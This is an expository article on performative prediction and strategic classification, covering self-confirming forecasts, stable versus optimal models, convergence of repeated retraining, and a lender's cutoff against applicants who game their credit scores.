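# Performative prediction and strategic classification: formal models of how people respond to learned systems

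## Predictions that change what they predict

Performative prediction is a branch of machine-learning theory about models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. Lending is the usual example. A bank estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default and charges a higher interest rate when the estimate is high. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk of default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field, uses this case to show that ordinary machine learning leaves out the effect of predictions on outcomes. The bank trained its model on earlier borrowers, so its estimates do not fit new borrowers whose interest rates depend on those estimates.

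*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), notes that the bank might remedy the interest-rate problem by predicting default separately for each rate. It is harder to deal with a second effect, in which some applicants know that a model scores them and change what it measures, such as their payment patterns. The correlations in the old data then stop holding. Strategic classification, an older line of work that performative prediction includes as a special case, studies this kind of response.

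A prediction can make the predicted outcome more likely or less likely. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, it sends drivers there and the road fills up. Sometimes the institution wants its prediction to fail. Some American school districts, for example, estimate each pupil's chance of graduating so that they can help the pupils with low estimates.

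A developer who ignores this effect notices only that new data no longer resemble the old, and the common reaction is to retrain the model. Whether retraining is sensible depends on what the developer wants from a model whose predictions affect its own data.

### The old argument about public forecasts

Economists noticed this problem long before computer scientists did. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in his 1928 habilitation thesis that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. His reason, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, was that a forecast published with authority causes economic activity that changes the outcome. Adjusting the forecast for this reaction does not seem to help, because the public reacts to the adjusted forecast too, which calls for another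 adjustment, and so on without end.

Two papers answered him in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon dealt with election forecasts, which may draw voters to the predicted winner or to the underdog. Both make the same argument, which can be written with one function. Let ŷ be the published forecast, such as a candidate's share of the vote, from 0 to 1, and let R(ŷ) be the share the candidate receives after people read it. A forecast confirms itself if ŷ = R(ŷ).

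Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain with a pencil and a square why such a forecast exists. The forecast runs along the bottom of the square and the outcome up the side, so the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right marks every forecast that comes true. The pencil draws R from R(0) on the left edge to R(1) on the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so if it stays inside the square and never leaves the paper, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. At that point, forecast and outcome agree. In one dimension this is the intermediate value theorem; for several quantities at once, the 1954 work used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The argument requires that outcomes stay within bounds and that R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

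The theorem proves that a self-confirming forecast exists, but it doesn't show that trial and error will lead to it. The philosopher Roger Buck took it to mean that a forecaster who keeps adjusting will eventually match the public's response, provided the adjustments converge. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood it. Suppose voters react so strongly against the polls that R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ. A forecaster who publishes 30% sees a result of 70%, publishes 70% next time and sees 30%, and continues to alternate forever, although a forecast of 50% would have come true at the first attempt.

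Someone can also know that the forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster would have to know R in full, including how far the public will believe the announcement, and may never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a richer setting, a model of general exchange under uncertainty, and found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

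Continuity is the assumption that matters most for machine learning, and it often fails. Doctors treat patients whose predicted risk passes a cut-off, and school counsellors give extra attention to pupils below one. At the cut-off, a tiny change in the score makes a large change in what happens next. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast for all forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for all higher ones. No single forecast is right, but a forecaster who tosses a fair coin to choose between 50% and a figure just above it is right on average, because the two errors cancel.

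Perdomo turns this trick into a general method, which the 1954 papers lacked. He considers predictions that influence outcomes but don't change people's recorded features. The forecaster first runs an algorithm that predicts case by case and keeps its errors balanced whatever the outcomes are. For each new person, the forecaster then picks one of the algorithm's past prediction rules at random. With enough data, the resulting forecasts match outcomes to any desired accuracy, even if the response jumps. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, prove a related result that allows features to change too. Their proof requires a convex loss, roughly a bowl-shaped error measure, and they show that without one even random mixtures can fail.

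### The distribution map and two standards for a model

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner identify three changes that came when Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning. First, the 1950s papers concerned one central forecast about an aggregate, whereas a bank's model, for example, makes a separate prediction for every applicant. Second, the response to a prediction may alter people's features as well as their outcomes. Third, researchers no longer assume that perfect prediction is possible, and without that assumption, one notion of a good forecast splits into two.

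A predictive model takes a person's features x, such as income and number of credit lines, and returns a prediction of an outcome y, such as default. Its behaviour depends on a list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ; the literature uses θ for the model itself as well. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one record z = (x, y), for example by the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The risk of a model is its expected loss on a population of records with distribution Q:

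Risk(θ, Q) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from Q.

Ordinary supervised learning holds the data distribution Q fixed and looks for the θ with the lowest risk. Performative prediction replaces Q with a **distribution map** D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying each model θ. The learner usually does not know this map and sees only samples from the distributions produced by the models it has deployed. The map does not specify how deployment changes the data, but it does assume that nothing else changes the distribution and that the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever came before it.

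To say how strong the response is, Perdomo and colleagues call the map ε-sensitive if

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models θ and θ′.

Here W is the earth mover's distance, the least work (mass times distance) needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if each were a heap of soil. The **sensitivity** ε bounds how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the parameters. When ε = 0, the data do not depend on the model, and the problem is ordinary supervised learning.

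The natural score for a model is its **performative risk**, its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The parameters appear twice, once in the predictions and once in the data, and everything difficult in the field comes from that. A model θₛ is **performatively stable** if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over all θ.

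Retraining a stable model returns the same model. A model θₒ is **performatively optimal** if it has the lowest performative risk of all models:

θₒ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ.

The formulas differ in a single symbol. Stability compares all models on the same data distribution, D(θₛ), whereas optimality evaluates each model on the distribution that it would itself cause. An optimal model never has a higher performative risk than a stable one, but neither property implies the other.

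Stability and optimality also differ in how they can be checked. To test for stability, one deploys the model, collects data, fits the best model to those data and sees whether it does better. Optimality can't be tested this way, as Kehrenberg and colleagues stress, because one would have to know how every other model would perform on data that nobody has seen. A much better model may exist even when the deployed one is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, in which nothing one hears contradicts what one believes.

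### How strategic classification supplies a map

The definitions don't specify how D(θ) arises. Strategic classification explains it by assuming that people change their features to get a better result, but only as far as the change is worth its cost. Perdomo and colleagues write the resulting map from θ to D(θ) as a procedure for generating one record.

1. Sample a person (x, y) from the population as it was before any model.
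2. Compute the person's **best response**, the new features x′ that maximise u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x), where u is the benefit of having features x′ under model θ and c is the cost of getting there from x.
3. Record the altered features together with the old outcome, (x′, y).

Repeated over the whole population, the recipe yields D(θ). In their credit simulation, applicants want a low predicted risk of default, so the benefit is u = −⟨θ, x′⟩, the negative of the model's weighted sum of features. The cost is ‖x′ − x‖² / 2ε, which grows with the square of the change. Setting the derivative of benefit minus cost to zero gives

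x′ = x − εθ

for the features that people can change, such as open credit lines; others, such as age, stay put. Everyone moves against the model's weights, and moves further where change is cheap (large ε). The constant ε in the cost then also bounds the sensitivity of the map, since two models θ and θ′ shift the same crowd to positions no more than ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart.

Step 3 keeps the old outcome y, so the applicants in this simulation look safer but repay no more often than before. The literature calls this **gaming**. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books because a model of school success counts the books at home. If changing the features also changed the outcome, it would be **improvement**, and step 3 would need a new y. The performatively optimal model in this setting has an older name in economics, the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the institution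 commits to a rule first, foreseeing how everyone will respond.

### A biased coin with three solutions

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how the two standards differ. Each person has one feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and an event happens to that person with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The model predicts ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The ordinary link between feature and event is μ, and ε is the strength of the response to the prediction. For example, the event could be repaying a loan, where good scores bring easier terms and bad scores bring harsher ones.

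With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, 70% of the +1 group and 30% of the −1 group repay before the lender uses any scores (θ = 0). A model fitted to these historical data has θ = μ = 0.2 and predicts these same rates. Once the lender uses the model, its predictions become inaccurate because its scores raise repayment in the +1 group to 74%.

A stable model must predict the rate it brings about, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. It predicts that 75% will repay, and 75% do. The model is calibrated, meaning that among people who receive a given prediction, the event happens with the predicted frequency.

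For the optimal model one needs the performative risk itself. If an event has probability p and the model predicts f, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². The first part is the unpredictability of the event, which no forecast can remove, and the second is the penalty for miscalibration. With the coin's values of p and f this becomes

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.33. Figures for the +1 group follow; the −1 group mirrors them.

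| Model | θ | Predicted | Happens | Unpredictability | Miscalibration | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static fit | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.183 |

The optimal model predicts 83% where the event happens 77% of the time. It has a lower loss than the stable model, without any new information about borrowers, because its exaggeration drives the two groups further apart and outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. Lower unpredictability reduces the loss by 0.0086, while the error in the predictions adds 0.0044.

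An analyst who looked only at the data collected under the optimal model would want to replace it, because a model with θ = 0.27 has a lower loss on those data (0.179 against 0.183). But deploying that model moves the groups back towards each other and raises its loss to 0.186. The static fit had an expected loss of 0.21 on the historical data, and its loss falls to 0.194 in use. A developer who watched only the loss would therefore conclude that the model was working better than expected, although its calibration had got worse.

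With these values, the difference in performative risk between stability and optimality is only about 0.004, but it can be much larger. In Perdomo's example of the jump at 50%, the forecaster who randomises around 50% is calibrated but has a performative risk of about 0.25, the worst that any forecast can have in that problem. A forecast of 0% has a risk of 0.01, since the event then happens one time in a hundred, and a forecast of 100% does equally well. Perdomo also proves that for yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, a forecast that passes a suitable set of calibration tests on its own data is stable. Calibration therefore guarantees that a forecast matches the outcomes it has produced, but not that those outcomes were good ones to produce.

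### Reward models

The same loop can arise in the training of language models. A developer shows people, called raters, two outputs a and b for the same request and asks which is better. A reward model learns from these choices to give each output a numerical score s. It usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which the probability that a rater prefers a to b is e^s(a) / (e^s(a) + e^s(b)). This equals 1 / (1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b))), so only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The developer then trains the language model, called the policy, to produce outputs with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from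 its starting point. If the developer later collects new comparisons, the raters judge outputs of the new policy, so the first reward model has influenced the data used to train the next one.

### Four views of what the learner should do

One approach is to retrain the model until it fits the data that its own predictions produce. This requires no knowledge of how people respond, and anyone can test whether it has worked. In the coin example, if repeated retraining converges, it leads to θ = 0.25 and probabilities that match the observed frequencies.

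Another approach is to anticipate the response and choose the model with the lowest performative risk, here θ = 0.33. This requires estimating the distribution map, including for models that nobody has deployed. It also means accepting a forecast that is known to be inaccurate.

A learner may instead model what causes the outcome. The bank would try to determine which of an applicant's features affect repayment and which are only correlated with it. Applicants who change features that affect repayment to raise their scores also repay more often, whereas changing features that are only correlated with it just makes them look more likely to repay.

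Under the fourth view, lowering loss does not justify every available means, and steering should be limited. Steering means lowering a model's loss by changing people's behaviour rather than by learning to predict it better. In the coin example, when the lender moves from the stable model to the optimal one, repayment in the −1 group falls from 25% to 23%, and the lender's predictions improve partly because more of these borrowers default.

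## Retraining until the model fits the data it causes

A lender can retrain its model without knowing why applicants respond to scores, or how strongly. It collects the records that follow each deployment, fits a new model to them, deploys it and repeats. Developers already do this when data drift for other reasons, and they often expect to keep doing it indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues treat retraining as a process that can converge. If it does, the lender can confirm that the model is stable using only current data, without trying out models it would rather not deploy.

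Two things could spoil this. Retraining might never settle, or it might settle on a poor model.

### The convergence theorem

Let G(θ) be the model a developer gets by deploying θ, collecting data from D(θ) and choosing the model with the lowest risk on those data. **Repeated retraining**, which the papers call repeated risk minimization, is the rule θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ). A model is stable if G(θ) = θ.

Besides ε-sensitivity, the theorem requires two conditions on the slope of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with the parameters.

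- The loss is smooth with constant β if changing a record by one unit changes the slope by at most β. The same limit applies to changes in θ.
- The loss is strongly convex with constant γ if changing θ by one unit changes the slope by at least γ. Such a loss curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2, so it has a single lowest point.

Under these conditions, Perdomo and colleagues prove that for any two models θ and θ′

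‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, exactly one stable model exists and retraining approaches it from any starting point. The proof compares what happens after deploying two different models.

1. Let F be the risk on the data from θ, and F′ the risk on the data from θ′, each as a function of the candidate model. F is lowest at G(θ) and F′ is lowest at G(θ′).
2. At the point G(θ′), the slope of F′ is zero. F differs from F′ only through the data, and the two distributions lie at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart. By smoothness, the slope of F at G(θ′) is therefore at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
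3. The slope of F is zero at G(θ) and, by strong convexity, grows by at least γ per unit of distance from there. At G(θ′) it is therefore at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖.
4. Steps 2 and 3 bound the same slope from above and below, so γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ βε‖θ − θ′‖. Dividing by γ gives the result.

(If a lowest point lies at the edge of the permitted range, the slope there need not be zero, and the proof uses an inequality instead.)

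By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a map that shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point, which here is the stable model θₛ. Setting θ′ = θₛ in the inequality shows that after t rounds of retraining, the distance to θₛ is at most (εβ/γ)^t times the initial distance.

In the coin example from the previous section, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is simply ε = 0.2. Each round of retraining sets θ to 0.2 + 0.2 times its last value. For the +1 group this gives:

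| Round | θ | Predicted | Happens | Distance from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.002 |

Every prediction equals the repayment rate of the round before, and the remaining error falls to a fifth each time.

### What fails without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition. In the first, the loss is βyθ with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes the outcome y equal to εθ. This loss is linear in θ, so it isn't strongly convex. Suppose the first model is θ = 0.01. The outcome is then slightly positive, and the best fit to a positive outcome is −1. That model makes the outcome negative, so the next best fit is +1, and retraining alternates between the two from then on, however small ε is. A stable model exists at θ = 0, but retraining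 reaches it only by starting there. In ordinary supervised learning, a lack of strong convexity usually just slows training, but here it can prevent convergence.

The second counterexample has a strongly convex loss with a kink, where the slope jumps. With ε = 0.1, retraining alternates between θ = 2 and θ = −5, because a small change in the data moves the lowest point of the loss from one kink to a distant one.

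In the third, the response is too strong. The loss is the squared error (y − θ)², for which β/γ = 1, and the outcome is y = 1 + εθ. If ε = 0.5, retraining approaches the stable model θ = 2. If ε = 1, no stable model exists, and retraining from 0 gives 1, 2, 3 and so on. If ε = 2, a stable model exists at θ = −1, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and keeps moving away from it. The voters in the previous section who react against the polls have a response of strength 1, exactly on the boundary, so the forecaster's error neither grows nor shrinks.

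Much weaker conditions are enough for a stable model to exist. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists for any ε if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters stay within a closed and bounded range. Their proof extends the fixed-point argument of 1954. If the response jumps, there may be no stable model. For example, if the outcome is 1 when θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise, no model fits its own data, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1.

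These examples show that the theorem would not hold for every problem if its limit on ε were higher. In a particular problem, retraining may still converge when ε exceeds the limit.

### Smaller steps and limited data

Finding the exact best fit in every round takes a lot of computation for large models, so Perdomo and colleagues also study repeated gradient descent, in which the developer takes one step downhill on the current data and deploys the result. In the coin example, a step that goes halfway to the best fit gives 0, 0.10, 0.16, 0.196, which still approaches 0.25 but more slowly. Their guarantee for this method needs a weaker response: for very small steps, ε must be below γ/(β + γ) instead of γ/β, which for the coin means ½ instead of 1. They leave open whether gradient descent is more fragile or their proof requires a stricter condition than necessary. In the polling example, smaller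 steps help even though the response is too strong for either guarantee. A forecaster who published 30%, saw 70% and moved only halfway would publish 50% and be right.

Real developers also see only samples of the distribution. With enough new records in every round, retraining still gets within any chosen distance of the stable model and stays there, provided that ε is below γ/2β, half the earlier limit. The number of records the theorem requires grows as the inverse of the chosen distance raised to the power m, where m is the number of features plus the outcome. With ten features and one outcome, halving the distance multiplies the required number of records by 2¹¹, or about two thousand. The bound covers the worst case, so ordinary problems may need far fewer records.

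### A simulation with credit data

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining beyond toy examples, using records of 18,357 loan applicants from a public competition dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Applicants could alter three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real estate loans they had. The lender used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a penalty on large weights that made the loss strongly convex. Applicants responded according to the gaming rule given earlier, x′ = x − εθ.

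Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Gradient descent showed the same pattern more slowly. A version with only two features made it possible to plot the performative risk. In that version, retraining ended near the optimal model when ε was small and jumped back and forth when it was large.

The theorem covered few of these results. The penalty gave γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the guarantee required ε to be below 0.027. Of the values tested, only 0.01 qualified. At that value, an applicant facing a weight of 1 on open credit lines would shift that feature by a hundredth of a standard deviation, since each feature had a standard deviation of one. No tested value of ε met the condition for gradient descent. Retraining worked at values of ε well above the guaranteed range, which counts in its favour, but a lender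 facing such values would have to try it to learn whether it works. The simulation provides little evidence about actual borrowers, because the response rule was an assumption and only the starting data were real.

### Near the optimum or as far from it as possible

Even when retraining settles, it finds a stable model, and the lender presumably wants a low performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two can't be too far apart:

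‖θₒ − θₛ‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

Here L bounds how fast the loss changes when a record changes, and d is the distance between the two models. The argument takes three steps.

1. On the data from the stable model, the stable model is the best fit. By strong convexity, the optimal model's loss on those data is higher by at least γd²/2.
2. On its own data, the optimal model does at least as well as the stable model does on its own. Moving from the stable model's data to its own must therefore lower the optimal model's loss by at least γd²/2.
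3. The two distributions lie at most εd apart, so this move can lower the loss by at most Lεd. Hence γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, which gives the bound.

For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, L is 2 and the bound is 0.4. The two points, 0.25 and 0.33, are only about 0.08 apart.

This result makes stability look like a good substitute for optimality. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, then showed that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of all. In their example, deploying θ turns every record into z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. Substituting z gives the performative risk:

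PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

The best fit to the data from θₜ is (εβ/γ)θₜ, so retraining converges to θ = 0 whenever ε is below γ/β. If ε is above γ/2β, the bracket is negative and the curve opens downwards, with its peak at θ = 0. When ε is between γ/2β and γ/β, retraining therefore always converges to the worst available model.

With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.8 and θ between −10 and 10, a developer who starts at θ = 10 gets records at 8 and a loss of −30. The best fit to these records is θ = 8, with a loss of −32, so retraining looks like an improvement. Once the developer deploys the new model, the records move to 6.4 and the loss rises to −19.2. The next round of retraining again lowers the loss slightly on current data, but the loss rises to −12.3 after deployment. Further rounds bring the loss toward 0, whereas keeping the first model would have held it at −30.

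The distance bound still holds here, but it doesn't rule out any permitted model. In this example L is 10, because the loss changes faster with the record when θ is large, so the bound allows a distance of 2 × 10 × 0.8 = 16. No permitted model is further than 10 from the stable one. As Miller and colleagues point out, widening the range of θ can make the loss from choosing the stable model arbitrarily large, and the bound grows with it. The bound is therefore informative only when L is small compared with γ/ε. A developer can calculate L and γ from the loss function, but ε describes how people respond, and retraining was supposed to work without that knowledge.

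A check for stability can't reveal any of this, but a record of the loss after each deployment would, because in the example the loss increases every time.

### Neural networks

The convergence theorem doesn't apply to neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by working with predictions instead of parameters. People respond to the scores a network gives them, not to its parameters, and two networks with different parameters may give the same scores. The usual losses are also strongly convex in the prediction. Squared error, for instance, is a parabola around the true outcome, whatever model made the prediction.

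Retraining provably converges to a single set of stable predictions if people respond weakly enough to a change in predictions and the average of any two available models is also an available model. Neural networks of a fixed size don't meet the second condition. For them, the proof covers squared error, allows a response only half as strong, and shows only that retraining gets close to the stable predictions. How close depends on how well the networks can approximate the true average outcome for given features.

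In exchange, Mofakhami and colleagues need a stricter measure of how far the data move than the earth mover's distance. They use the χ² divergence, which compares how common each kind of record is under two models and becomes infinite if one model produces records that the other never does. This excludes the kind of response in the credit simulation, where each new model shifts the 18,357 records to new positions. They also assume a limit on how rare deployment can make any kind of record. The stricter measure is necessary, because they construct a case in which the response is measured by the earth mover's distance and retraining alternates between two models however small ε is.

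They tested the result on the same credit data with a different model of how applicants respond. The lender rejects an applicant with a probability equal to the predicted risk plus a constant r, and a rejected applicant replaces their alterable features with those of another applicant drawn at random. A network with six hidden units predicted the risk. The theory guarantees convergence for networks when r exceeds 0.67, and retraining converged at r = 0.7 and r = 0.9. It also converged with networks of up to 32 hidden units. Because every applicant is rejected with a probability of at least r, the guarantee applies only to a lender who rejects at least two thirds of even the safest applicants. The theory doesn't establish whether retraining converges for lower values of r.

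Mofakhami and colleagues interpret the stable network as one that relies less on the features people can alter. Each round of retraining pairs the same outcomes with newly shuffled values of those features, so the features stop predicting the outcomes. If this is right, retraining can make a model more robust to gaming without anyone specifying which features people manipulate.

### Responses that jump

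A cut-off, such as a school's threshold for giving pupils extra help, violates the theorem's limit on ε. Perdomo's randomised method from the previous section handles the jump at a cut-off, provided that features don't change. To keep the errors balanced, it can use an algorithm that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005.

For a new pupil and a possible prediction p between 0 and 1, the algorithm adds up its past errors (outcome minus prediction), giving more weight to cases where the pupil and prediction were similar to the new pupil and p. If the sum is positive at p = 1, past predictions of this kind were too low, and the algorithm predicts 1. If the sum is negative at p = 0, it predicts 0. Otherwise, it finds a point where the sum crosses zero by repeatedly halving the interval. The next error then can't systematically add to the earlier ones. This holds even if an opponent chooses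 the outcome after seeing the prediction, so it also holds when people respond to the prediction, however abruptly.

The method needs only a modest amount of data. Perdomo measures success by whether the errors average out to zero when weighted by each of a list of functions of the features and the prediction. With 100 such functions and a million records, his bound keeps every weighted average error below about 0.02 with 95% probability. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features. However, the forecaster must update the prediction rule after every record, which is more practical for a website than for a school.

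Since passing the right tests makes a forecaster stable, Perdomo concludes that such algorithms naturally lead to stability rather than optimality. He also points out that the outcomes look exactly like random draws from the forecaster's own probabilities, so someone who studied the data might conclude that the forecasts were excellent and had not influenced the outcomes.

### Strong feedback

One condition remains, that the response must be weak. On a video site it probably isn't, because the site's predictions decide what visitors see. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average outcome for an item with features x has two parts:

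average outcome = s(x) + b × (the deployed model's prediction for x).

The first part, s(x), is the stable signal, such as the quality of a video, which doesn't depend on the model. The number b is the strength of the feedback. (Hardt calls it β, but β already stands for smoothness above.) The coin example has this form with b = 0.2 if we measure probabilities from ½. In Hardt's model, deployment may also change how often each kind of item appears, as long as no kind disappears or newly arises. This doesn't affect retraining, because the best prediction for each x depends only on the outcomes at that x.

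With squared error, plain retraining replaces each prediction with s(x) plus b times the last one, and it converges only if b lies between −1 and 1. Hardt adds a penalty of λ times the square of the prediction, which divides every new prediction by 1 + λ. Retraining then converges whenever the absolute value of b is below 1 + λ, so a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the feedback is. Developers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty limits how much the model's effect on outcomes carries into its next predictions. Perdomo and colleagues had already used a similar penalty to make retraining converge when the loss is convex but not strongly convex.

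Suppose a video's quality alone would earn it 8 minutes of watch time above the average, and b = 3. Without a penalty, the predictions run 0, 8, 32, 104 and so on. With λ = 6, they approach 8/(1 + 6 − 3) = 2. This limit has the right sign, and if b is the same for all videos, sorting videos by their limits ranks them correctly by quality. But the limit is a poor forecast, because the site predicts 2 minutes above the average and observes 8 + 3 × 2 = 14.

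Without a penalty, the stable prediction solves f = 8 + 3f, so f = −4. The site predicts that visitors will watch this good video for 4 minutes less than average and hides it, which makes the prediction correct. The stable predictions for all videos are accurate, but they rank the videos in reverse order of quality. With feedback this strong, a site has to choose between predictions that match outcomes and predictions that follow quality. Penalised retraining produces predictions that follow quality.

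The ranking becomes less accurate when the feedback differs between items, a case Hardt also analyses. For example, another video might have s = 10 and an audience that ignores the site's recommendations, so that b = 0. With the same penalty, its prediction settles at 10/7, or about 1.4, below the 2 for the video with s = 8. The better video ranks lower because it gains less from promotion. If s and b also change over time, a large enough penalty still makes the first model's influence fade, but the predictions may not approach a fixed value.

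Retraining also provides evidence about the strength of the feedback. In Hardt's model, each change in the predictions is b/(1 + λ) times the previous change, so three successive models are enough to calculate b. For the coin, the first three values of θ are 0, 0.20 and 0.24, so the changes are 0.20 and 0.04. With λ = 0, their ratio is b = 0.2. The first refit gives the signal, 0.2, so the stable model is θ = 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. The lender can deploy it immediately instead of approaching it through repeated retraining. The calculation works even when retraining would diverge, as long as b isn't exactly 1.

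Hardt's formula assumes that each model is fitted to the whole population. A lender that sees only a sample has to divide one small, noisy difference by another. With 1,000 borrowers per round, its estimate of b has a standard error of about 0.1, half the value of b itself, and reducing the error to 0.01 takes roughly 100,000 borrowers per round. The estimate also goes wrong if borrowers' circumstances change between rounds, because the lender mistakes part of that change for a response to its model. With enough data and a steady environment, the lender can locate the stable model and also calculate the optimal θ of 0.33, even though it has never deployed it. Both calculations use the same two numbers, 0.2 for the signal and 0.2 for the feedback.

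## Anticipating how people will respond and optimising for it

A lender that knows how borrowers react to its scores can predict what would happen under each model it might deploy and choose the one with the lowest performative risk, instead of retraining until the model stops changing. Researchers in strategic classification took this approach before the term "performative prediction" existed, starting with people who game a published rule.

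### A game between an institution and its applicants

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) aims to design classifiers that stay accurate when everyone knows how they work. Institutions often keep their scoring rules secret to prevent gaming, but rules leak, outsiders can infer them from past decisions, and the law sometimes requires disclosure. The paper models classification as a game between two players, here a lender and an applicant.

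1. The lender publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects any given list of features.
2. The applicant, whose true features are x, sees the rule and presents features x′, at a cost c(x, x′).
3. The lender applies f to x′. Its decision is correct if it matches h(x), the right decision for the applicant's original features.

Applicants make the lowest-cost change to their features that gets them accepted, but only if it costs less than acceptance is worth to them. Because h depends on the original features, every change counts as gaming. In the simplest version, the lender knows the costs, the population and h. In a more realistic version, it knows only the costs and has to learn the rest from labelled examples of people's true features.

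The lender wants to make as many correct decisions as possible. If it chooses its rule by working out how applicants would respond to each one, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, which is also a performative optimum. Deploying a rule f produces a distribution D(f) of altered features x′ with the original labels y = h(x). If a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a correct one a loss of 0, the performative risk of f is the probability that f(x′) differs from y, so the rule with the most correct decisions has the lowest performative risk. A stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, where each side's choice is the best reply to the other's.

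### A cutoff that allows for gaming

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose 2,000 loan applicants have credit scores spread evenly between 500 and 700, ten to each point. Those at 600 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant and each added point costs 0.02, so applicants will raise their scores by up to 50 points to be accepted, assuming they still do so when they would only break even. The added points don't make anyone more likely to repay.

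If nobody could change their score, a cutoff of 600 would sort everyone correctly. When applicants can game their scores, everyone with a true score of at least 550 reaches 600, and the lender accepts 500 unqualified people. A lender that foresees this sets the cutoff at 650. Only applicants whose true score is at least 600 find it worthwhile to reach 650, so the lender again sorts everyone correctly.

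Retraining in small steps doesn't reach that cutoff. When the cutoff is 610, all applicants with true scores between 560 and 610 present a score of exactly 610, and the lender can't tell them apart. Of these 500 people, 400 are unqualified, so on the current data the lender would make fewer errors with a cutoff just above 610, which would reject them all. The lender raises the cutoff by a point, and most of them raise their scores to match. This continues until 625, where half of those who moved are unqualified and rejecting the whole group would cause as many errors as accepting it.

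Once the cutoff reaches 625, the current data give the lender no reason to raise it further. At 630, for instance, the group at the cutoff contains 300 qualified and 200 unqualified people, so a higher cutoff appears to add 100 errors. If the lender deployed 631 anyway, the ten applicants with the lowest true scores would give up, the others would move up to the new cutoff, and errors would fall from 200 to 190. Every cutoff from 625 to 650 is stable, but only 650 is optimal. Retraining upwards from 600 stops at 625, the worst of the stable cutoffs, with 250 wrong decisions.

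### How hard the best rule is to find

The example is easy because a score is a single number. With many features, there are far too many possible rules to compare one by one. Hardt and colleagues show that the problem still reduces to choosing one cutoff if the cost is separable, meaning that it has the form

c(x, x′) = max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)).

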